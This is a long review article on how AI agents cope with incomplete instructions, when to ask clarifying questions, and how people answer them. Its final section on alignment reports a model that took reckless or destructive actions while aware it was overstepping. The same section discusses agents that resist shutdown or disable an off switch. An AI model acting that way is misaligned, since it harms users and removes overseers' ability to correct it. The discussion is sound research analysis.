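The mediator closed about 60% of the gap for each model. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory tool that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. The difference may be explained by the mediator's rule to take numbers and details only from the user's messages and ignore what the AI wrote. A plain summary can easily carry over the AI's wrong guesses as if the user had agreed to them.

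By the last turn of these tests, the user has stated everything the model needs, and the results with the single list show that models can use it. Training also helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem by themselves because the user has left out necessary information, which is true early in a conversation but not by the end.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small open models in two stages. In the first, the models learned from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail, and to answer only when they had enough information. The second stage used two copies of the same model. One copy read all the pieces in a single list, while the other read them across a conversation that included its own earlier replies. For each token of the final answer, the training moved the second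 copy's probabilities closer to those of the first. In effect, the model learned from its own behaviour with the list. On maths problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | All pieces in one list | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
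| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. Only the smallest model got noticeably worse at problems that came as a single list, dropping 7.6 points. With a little extra training on examples of each new task, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and software commands.

The first stage, which taught the model to wait, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, about two-fifths of the way to its score with the list. The rest of the improvement came from the second stage, which taught it to combine details from different turns. Simply telling the models to wait until they had every value they needed worked much less well. It helped two of the five but hurt the other three, and Llama 3.1 8B fell to 31.3%.

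Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own replies hurt its performance. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. Splitting the instructions had lowered scores by an average of 18.6 points, and replacing the replies raised them by an average of only 2.7. This suggests that wrong guesses in earlier replies were not the whole problem.

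The average change was small because large gains and losses largely offset each other. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for software commands but fell by 13 for programming, where an earlier reply may contain code that the model can build on. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length had nearly the same effect, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

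Some of these changes were probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their single-reply edits, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time. A long row of identical replies is also unusual, and may have confused some models. But the result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model has trouble with details scattered over several turns even when none of its own guesses come between them.

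### How large the effect is now

The 39% from 2025 is probably too high for newer models, but the effect persists. On the original six tasks, Li and colleagues found that splitting the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4, GPT-4o's by 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2's by 21.1 and Qwen3 14B's by 22.4. On average, the models lost roughly a quarter of their scores.

Part of the improvement comes from differences between the experiments. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study and fewer in the new one, though the model hadn't changed. In the new study, the newer Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost about 43 points, more than the older and much smaller GPT-4o-mini. A model that does better with complete instructions doesn't necessarily lose less when the instructions arrive in pieces.

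The loss is smaller when a model answers questions using documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions, each requiring several facts, into pieces and tested ten models with seven document search methods. Scores fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, and Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. As in the original study, the models mainly became less consistent. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, while scores on the good runs hardly changed.

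Information can also be lost when a system has to search for documents. An ordinary keyword search found far fewer of the right documents when the question was written as a list of clues, even in a single message. Methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords were much less affected by the rewording. Restating all the clues at the end fully restored the original performance of these methods, but only partly restored that of the others. Even when both versions of a question led to all the right documents, the models scored 11.6 points lower if the question had come in pieces.

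In these experiments, the loss from receiving information late or in pieces ranged from almost nothing to nearly half of a model's score. None of them included the strongest models of late 2026, and training can evidently remove much of the problem. Developers would have to test how well their agent performs when information arrives in pieces, because its scores on complete instructions don't measure this.

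### When the answer comes late

The second cost is delay. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give an example much like the manager's: an agent spends 30 steps building the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They describe the loss with a simple model, in which the value of information at time $t$ has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t) \leq \mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr).$$

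Here $\mathrm{VOI}(0)$ is the value of having the missing detail at the start. The commitment $C(t)$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's work already depends on that detail. Gulati and colleagues define it as the share of the steps so far that depend on the detail. Taken literally, this would make any answer worthless right after the first step if that step depended on the detail, because it would be 100% of the work so far. It makes more sense to divide the number of dependent steps taken so far by the total number of dependent steps in the task.

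Suppose the sales report takes 40 steps. The agent spends the first 10 finding and cleaning the data, which it has to do for any kind of quarter, and the other 30 dividing the sales into quarters and building tables and charts. If knowing the right kind of quarter at the start would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points, learning it at step 10 would still add all 40 points. By step 25, the agent has taken half of the steps that depend on the answer, so learning it then would add at most 20 points. The mailing list doesn't matter until the agent sends the report, so that answer keeps its full value until just before then.

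The limit holds only if the agent can't redo its work. An agent that learns about the fiscal quarters at step 25 can rebuild its tables, which takes time but may give the manager a perfect report. Experiments are needed to show whether it actually does this or only relabels the columns.

Gulati and colleagues took 84 underspecified tasks from the *LHAW* study and supplied the missing information partway through. They counted how many steps each model needed with complete instructions, then sent the information in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. A message might say, for example, that the result should be in a particular file format. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment tests only the effect of timing. The researchers ran more than 6,000 trials with up to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted a task as solved if any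 of three attempts succeeded.

MCP-Atlas is a collection of short tasks that use many software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of software faults. The table shows the share of tasks solved in each:

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
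| Source of the data (MCP-Atlas) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Source of the data (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The steepest fall is in the first row. Agents that learned the goal of an MCP-Atlas task after 10% of the work did nearly as well as if they had known it from the start. Learning it after 30% of the work gave only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it after 70% gave none. The row covers only 18 combinations of task and model, though, so the fall between 10% and 30% amounts to five fewer successes.

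Late clarification still helped agents on SWE-Bench Pro. Those that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through a task solved 68% of the tasks, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it, and late information about the goal or the data helped too. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than none. The closest support for it comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents that learned the source of the data at 90% did slightly worse than those that never learned it, but the difference is only two or three cases.

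The software results may overstate how useful late information is. With complete instructions, agents solved some of these tasks in a single step, so the message arrived at that first step regardless of its nominal timing. Still, a late correction could plausibly help with software, because an agent can usually edit a program after writing it. Editing can introduce errors, though. Gulati and colleagues describe an example in which agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. The agents tried to convert their existing figures and sometimes made rounding and formatting mistakes.

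Late information also wastes work, even when it helps. On a third collection of tasks, which simulates office work at a company, every step the agent took before a message that arrived 10% of the way through the task also appeared in the fully informed agent's work. When the message arrived 90% of the way through, 21.7% of the earlier steps did not appear there. Some of those steps were still useful because they taught the agent where things were.

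### When agents ask

The same researchers also let three models ask questions in 100 sessions each, using tasks from the office collection:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gulati and colleagues call these sessions unscripted, but the models' instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask the user for any missing details. Without that warning, the models would probably have asked even fewer questions.

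The researchers conclude that none of the models asks at the right time. For questions about the goal, this conclusion depends heavily on MCP-Atlas, where information about the goal lost most of its value early. In the office tasks, its timing made no clear difference, because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions versus 3%), although it asked later and less often. The timing of a question evidently matters less than whether the agent can do the task.

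An agent can also have good reason to ask late, because some gaps show only once it has opened the database. Reading doesn't commit the agent to anything, so $C(t)$ in the formula stays at zero however many steps the reading takes. The best time to ask is therefore after the agent has looked at its materials and before it builds anything that depends on the answer, as in SWE-Clar.

### One specification and a fresh start

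Both costs suggest using the conversation to write a specification, and then giving that specification to an agent that hasn't seen the conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend a simple version to anyone whose chat has gone wrong: ask the model to consolidate everything you have told it, and paste the result into a new chat. For the sales report, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. The agent opens last year's report and the sales database, but doesn't start on the new report.
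2. It asks the manager about the quarters, the refunds and the mailing list, in one message if the questions don't depend on one another.
3. It writes the original request and the answers as a single instruction, and marks anything it has assumed.
4. The manager reads the instruction and corrects it.
5. A new agent, or the same one with an empty conversation, builds the report from the corrected instruction.

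The result of the third step could be quite short: "Report net sales for fiscal quarters, with the first quarter starting on 1 February. Count each refund in the quarter of the original sale. Use the finance team's database. Send a spreadsheet to the five direct reports. This assumes the same layout as last year."

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. People had checked the single lists against the original instructions, so the 95% that models kept with them shows what a new conversation can achieve when the list is perfect. The mediator is closer to practice, since a model has to extract the instruction from a messy conversation, and it closed only about 60% of the gap. Some of the remaining loss presumably came from details that the mediator dropped or distorted. If a model copies each of ten details correctly 97% of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 74% of cases.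 The manager's check in the fourth step is meant to catch such mistakes, and reading five sentences takes less than a minute.

The instruction should contain the manager's final answers and leave out the ones they replaced. If the manager first says "gross" and later "net", a transcript contains both, and an agent reading it has to work out which one counts. The instruction should also leave out the first agent's guesses, unless that agent labels them as assumptions. Otherwise the new agent will treat a guess as something the manager asked for and repeat the mistake that starting fresh was meant to remove.

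Some of the old conversation is worth keeping, such as the agent's discovery that a database is out of date or a piece of code that works. When Li and colleagues blanked out everything the model had said, it did worse at programming, so discarding all earlier work can also do harm. The agent can add what it has discovered to the instruction and pass on finished files that don't depend on any disputed choice. It should remove a half-built report that covers the wrong quarters, because a new agent that finds the file may continue it.

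The same approach works for later corrections. The agent adds the change to the specification and rebuilds everything that depends on it, in line with Brooker's advice to revise the specification instead of the code. A patch is better when the change is small and separate, such as a different title, or when the rest of the report took hours to build.

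## What people can and cannot tell a system that asks

A corrected instruction improves the report only if the manager's answers were right. Most experiments on clarifying questions use a simulated user that has every answer. A real manager may not know how the company treats refunds, or may approve a list of assumptions without reading it.

### Answering questions or writing a description

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways for people to tell a language model what they want, using 388 participants. Some wrote a short paragraph, while others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The topics were which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted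 their judgements from what they had told it.

On all three topics, answering yes/no questions led to better predictions than writing a paragraph, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. GPT-4 also asked open questions and invented examples for people to judge. Across all the comparisons, questions led to better predictions than the paragraph more often than not. People generally found answering no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. This is direct evidence that questions can save effort in a way that counting bits doesn't measure, though each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic.

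On email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be chance, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". They probably hadn't thought of universities while writing the rule. People writing a general rule have to anticipate cases, which they don't have to do when judging a single address. Asking about invented addresses was also the only kind of questioning on this topic that did significantly better than no information.

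### Recognising a right answer and producing one

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, compared approving an answer with supplying one. They gave 15 programmers three tasks, each of which was to find the one correct program among five AI-suggested programs. For one task, the programmers saw all five programs straight away. For another, they first approved or rejected two tests, each of which showed an input and a proposed output. For the third, they saw only the inputs and had to supply the outputs. The assistant then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

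| | No tests | Approve or reject outputs | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The only statistically significant difference in correct choices was between 40% and 84%. Both kinds of test significantly reduced the reported load, but the times did not differ significantly. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs left to read.

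One of the tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of the people who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. To produce 0, a person has to think of looking before the start of the list, whereas someone who sees 0 only has to check it against the description.

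This doesn't prove that they would have rejected a wrong answer. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have approved 3 if that had been the proposed answer, and a careless person would have approved 0 too. Another task, in which the program had to accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore, provides better evidence. One proposed test wrongly required the program to accept "Hello_world". Everyone who saw this test rejected it, while one of the five people who had to supply the result got it wrong.

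A simulated user who never makes mistakes helps more by supplying the correct output than by approving or rejecting a proposed one. On a set of short programming problems, one approval or rejection raised an older OpenAI model's success rate from 49% to 68%, and one supplied output raised it to 77%. Human error can reverse this order. Suppose four equally likely programs give four different outputs for the same input. Supplying the correct output identifies the program and gives two bits of information, while a correct answer to "Is the output 0?" gives 0.81 bits. But if the person supplies the right output only half the time, and otherwise gives one of the other three at random, their answer gives only 0.21 bits. In this example, supplying the output is more informative than a correct yes-or-no answer only if the person gets the output right more than about three-quarters of the time.

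Concrete examples also help people ask their own questions. One programmer had trouble with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they asked whether the list 1, 2, 4, 1 meant multiplying 1, 2 and 4. Similarly, a manager who isn't sure what "fiscal" means at the company may recognise "1 February to 30 April" as the right quarter.

The two studies used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so their findings about the AI are out of date. A current model would probably ask better questions and write fewer faulty programs, but people still find it easier to check an answer than to think of one.

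### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets. One bet might have a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money.

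Those people had no fixed ranking of the bets for a question to uncover. The same can happen with the sales report. The manager may say yes to "Do you want a short report?" but answer "none" to "Which of these ten tables can I leave out?" An agent that asks only one of these questions will record the answer as a firm preference. If the choice matters, it is worth asking both, because conflicting answers suggest that the manager hasn't decided yet.

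Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. They compared the average judgements of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is reassuring about one five-minute conversation, but averages can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Everyone also judged the final cases in the same format, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic got their result by changing the format.

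### Questions people can't answer, or are tired of answering

Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a test that requires a user to supply the hundredth prime number. A wrong guess can do more harm than no answer, because the assistant removes every program that disagrees with the guess, including all the correct ones. The researchers therefore recommend letting people skip a question. The manager can still help by answering "I don't know, ask finance", because the agent then learns who does know.

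There is less evidence about fatigue. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues answered questions for only five minutes, so the study can't show much about how carefully someone would answer a fortieth question. But some people take shortcuts even early on. Among the programmers who saw five programs without tests, one chose a program without running any, and two others tested only some, which they picked on a first guess.

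Once a tired manager's answers become less reliable than the agent's own guesses, further questions make the report worse. The agent should therefore ask the important questions first and use the default page layout without asking.

### What people overlook after they have answered

People may also pay less attention to the result because the system asked them something. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 participants, who each got AI recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation was a lock they could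 install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations fitted people's wishes better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. Most participants also said that answering took little effort. But participants accepted more faulty recommendations too. When the fault concerned something the system had asked about, 60% accepted the recommendation, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

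These figures allow a rough estimate of how much good the questions have to do. If a share $e_0$ of recommendations is faulty without questions and $e_1$ with them, people end up with fewer faulty recommendations only if

$$0.52\,e_1 < 0.39\,e_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_1 < 0.75\,e_0.$$

In tasks like these, then, questions have to prevent at least a quarter of the faults just to make up for the weaker checking. Most questions in the programming experiments would probably prevent that many, but two easy questions that only make an agent look attentive might not.

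The participants had nothing at stake, and people might check more carefully when buying a lock for their own door. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting a recommendation that visibly reflects their answer. Either way, an agent that has asked about a topic should check its own work on that topic especially carefully, because the person is less likely to check it.

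### What interviewers learn from misunderstandings

Software teams have long used interviews to find out what customers want. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) held 34 practice interviews in which 18 people, including a physician, an art historian and several software engineers, described software they would like to have. One analyst conducted every interview and collected 232 remarks that seemed ambiguous, about seven per interview.

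The misunderstandings the analyst noticed at once were the easiest to deal with. One customer wanted an app that showed when the next bus would arrive and where it was. The analyst couldn't see why the location mattered if the app already gave the time. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, so they could choose another way to travel. Ferrari and colleagues argue that such moments are valuable because they bring out tacit knowledge, which the customer has but hasn't passed on. An agent that notices an odd request could likewise learn more by asking what the request is for than by offering two interpretations.

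Other misunderstandings went unnoticed for a while. A mother wanted an automatic baby swing with "novelty in the movement", and the analyst assumed that she meant changes in speed. The analyst realised that she meant direction only when she described the controls, with three swings in one direction and two in another. Neither of them had any reason to ask earlier, because the wrong reading made sense. They found the mistake by talking through how someone would use the product, without a working prototype.

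Either-or questions can also mislead. Another customer wanted a website "connected to a social network". The analyst asked whether this meant building a social network into the site or linking to existing ones, and the customer said both. A manager offered only fiscal or calendar quarters may pick one when the board needs the other.

Ferrari and colleagues describe the interviews as a basis for their categories rather than a rigorous experiment, and one of the researchers was the analyst. Their count leaves out misunderstandings that nobody discovered. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) found in *Interview review* that going over interviews afterwards revealed many ambiguities missed at the time. An agent can reread a whole conversation in seconds, so it could do the same before it starts building.

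### When several people want different things

The example so far has involved only one manager. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) notes that interviewers may also have to resolve conflicting viewpoints. The sales director may want gross figures because bonuses depend on them, while the finance director wants net. If the agent asks only one of them, the report will follow that person's wishes, and the conflict will come up after the email has gone out.

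Asking everyone doesn't always produce an answer either. Suppose three directors rank three ways of organising the report:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | By region | By product | By customer |
| Finance | By product | By customer | By region |
| Marketing | By customer | By region | By product |

Two of the three directors prefer regions to products, two prefer products to customers, and two prefer customers to regions. If the agent compares two options by majority vote and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with regions and products leads to a report by customer, while starting with products and customers leads to a report by region. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Asking the directors more about what they want can't remove it, because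 each has already given a complete and honest answer.

The useful question here is who decides. A written specification has the same problem and can hide it, since all three directors might sign a document that promises "a suitable breakdown of sales".

### Asking less by remembering

An agent that has worked with the manager before may not need to ask. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, tested whether models can learn from earlier sessions how a particular person leaves things out of instructions. For example, a programmer who asks to "normalize" data could mean either of two standard calculations, but may always mean the same one.

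In one experiment, simulated programmers with fixed habits gave each of 12 models 300 ambiguous programming requests. The model could ask questions or submit programs for up to eight turns. In one condition, it also saw five finished sessions with the same user. Seeing these sessions raised the share of requests solved in the first reply for every model, by 15.6 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving from 24.3% to 60.3%. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points on average, so the earlier sessions mainly reduced the number of turns needed.

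Xu and colleagues then gave three of the models sessions with other users instead. They also tried adding a separate check, in which a language model looked for consistent evidence in the user's history and either pointed to the most useful session or said what was still unclear. The shares solved in the first reply were:

| Earlier sessions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
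| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Five with other users | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Five with the same user | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user, with the added check | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from other users' sessions as from the user's own, so it had mostly learned how such conversations usually go. GLM-5.2 learned more about the individual user. Other users' sessions may have helped more than they normally would, because the researchers built every user's habits from the same six kinds of ambiguity.

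Memory was still much less effective than a complete description, which let GPT-5.5 solve 89% of the original problems on the first attempt. The simulated users also never changed their habits, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when an old answer is no longer true.

### When an old answer no longer fits

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users who had changed their minds during earlier conversations. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the full conversations, it followed an outdated preference in 16% of cases. When it relied on one of seven memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of past conversations, it did so in 22% to 49%.

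The systems often retrieved both the old and the new preference but didn't make clear which one applied. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, one system retrieved both in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. With another system, accuracy was 53% when the model was given only the new preference and 26% when it was given both. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average, so asking a model to reconsider is a poor substitute for checking with the user.

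A preference can also be current but not apply to the task at hand. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user's preference for concise writing shouldn't lead an agent to leave required details out of a team report. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private, one-on-one appointments and once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, an agent that treats this mild preference as the main filter could delay her care. According to *Beyond Similarity* (2026), stored memories also affect the settings that agents choose when they use tools, so an agent could send today's report to an old mailing list.

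Asking again every time isn't the answer. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts it as a mistake to act on a preference that has changed, but also to ask about something the user has already answered. The ask-or-act rule offers a way to choose between them. If a stored preference was right when the agent recorded it and has a 1% chance of changing each month, the probability that it still holds after $t$ months is about

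$$p(t) = 0.99^{t}.$$

For the draft report, the agent needed to be only 60% sure, so it could reuse the stored answer for about four years. For the email to forty people, it needed to be 98.3% sure, and the stored answer falls below that after two months, so the agent should confirm it before sending. It should store the date and task with each answer so it can tell how old a preference is and what it was about.

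## Checking with people as a goal for advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers have considered giving a machine more capable than people a complete statement of human values to pursue without further instructions. Nobody knows how to write such a statement, and Herd (2024) argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers don't need one. They could instead build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, whose central goal is to "do what I mean and check". It would carry out instructions as the person meant them, and check with the person when the meaning was unclear or the consequences were large. People could then decide over time what they want from the far future.

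### What the system would aim for

Herd compares the system to a good employee. If the boss wants a European division, the employee brings plans to the boss before committing any money, even if the plans would clearly work. An employee who is certain that the boss needs a holiday still asks before clearing the calendar. The employee has no doubt about what the boss wants, but their goal is to follow the boss's instructions, and the boss hasn't told them to clear it.

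Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an older article, ranks designs by how much the system understands about its user. For a request to cure a patient's cancer, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What the system understands | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Only the stated task | May propose a cure that kills the patient, which the user has to veto |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | What people generally care about | Plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts, so the user has less to correct |
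| Do What You Know I Understood | What the user expects to happen | Reports any point where it expects something else |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Why the user is asking | Infers that the user wants the patient to be healthier |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What the user might want after learning more | Warns the user about facts that could change their mind |
| Extrapolated volition | What the user would want if they were as smart as the system | Does that |

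Herd's proposal uses the middle levels and leaves out the last. A system higher up the table needs fewer corrections, but it may be right so often that users stop checking its plans, a danger Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". A system that is right 99% of the time still gets about ten in every thousand requests wrong. People already check less on harder work. According to The Decoder, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks on Anthropic's interface for developers, but 67% on complex ones, though complex tasks may just involve too many actions for anyone to approve.

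### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

Herd would make checking part of the system's goal. In an older approach, the system checks because it doesn't know what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

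$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and earns more as it learns which is right, so it has a reason to ask questions even if nobody has told it to.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items of office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might take this as a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the preference is weak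 and make 50 of each, worth 50.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. Suppose an agent could free up storage by deleting ten-year-old sales records. It estimates an 80% chance that deleting them is worth 10 to the manager, and a 20% chance that an auditor needs them, which would make deleting them worth −30.

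| What the agent does | Nobody needs the records (80%) | The auditor needs them (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes deletion and waits | +10 | 0 | +8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next best choice. This is the ask-or-act rule again, with a veto in place of an answer. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of waiting is

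$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly and zero when the robot is certain.

If the manager decides wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, however, waiting is worth $8 - 14\varepsilon$, which is still better than deleting the records unless the manager is wrong more than 43% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that nobody needs the records, deleting them is worth 9.6 on average and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.2\varepsilon$, so waiting is better only if the manager is wrong less than 3% of the time. Sometimes the machine should ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that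 is wrongly 99% sure will also ignore people who could have corrected it.

Checking with people can keep an advanced system safe only if the system recognizes when it is unsure and aims to find the true answer. The person must also understand what they are approving, and there must be a way to correct mistakes. Critics have challenged each of these premises.

### Does the system notice that it is unsure?

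An agent can be unsure about a detail and certain about something much more important. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to ask which colour they prefer, but it can't learn from any answer about colours that people don't want the paperclips. Its hypothesis space is wrong, as in the guessing games, but the stakes are much higher.

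Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system can have too much doubt. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers need to represent the uncertainty accurately, but this conclusion gives little guidance on how to do so.

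Herd suggests that the person instruct the system to check before it does anything consequential, and to predict the consequences in several internal reviews, so that checking doesn't depend on doubt alone. An agent that was sure about the old sales records would then still ask before deleting them, provided it recognised deletion as consequential. It might not ask if it mistook the records for temporary files.

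### Does it want the true answer?

The title of the Astral Codex Ten article refers to an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubts that assistance games will keep advanced AI under control. An agent that asks only because it is unsure will stop asking once it has learned all it can. Supporters can answer that an agent no longer needs to ask once it has correctly learned what people want. But if its designers gave it the wrong set of possible goals, it will settle on a wrong one and have no reason to let anyone correct it. Even while it is still unsure, it may resist being switched off because it expects to do better by staying on and learning more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off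 switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

Herd's design avoids part of this problem, because the employee who is certain about the holiday still asks. But developers would have to train the goal of checking with people into the system. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) now considers this harder, but also more likely to be what developers try. Current training rewards models for carrying out the latest instruction. A capable system told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.

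Herd proposes ranking the system's instructions: first, shut down when told to; second, stay open to new instructions; third, carry out the latest one. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy hack, but notes that current models already handle ranked goals fairly well. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A system that remembers its own conclusions about how these goals fit together could end up with priorities nobody chose.

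Getting language models to understand people seems to be easier than getting them to ask about what someone has left out. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. The newer models in SWE-Clar rarely misread a requirement that the client had stated in full.

A model can also understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic's June 2026 safety report on Mythos 5 found that the model's behaviour was more aligned than that of other developers' models, but that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. Understanding the user's wishes better wouldn't fix this, because the model already knew enough to stop and check.

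### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

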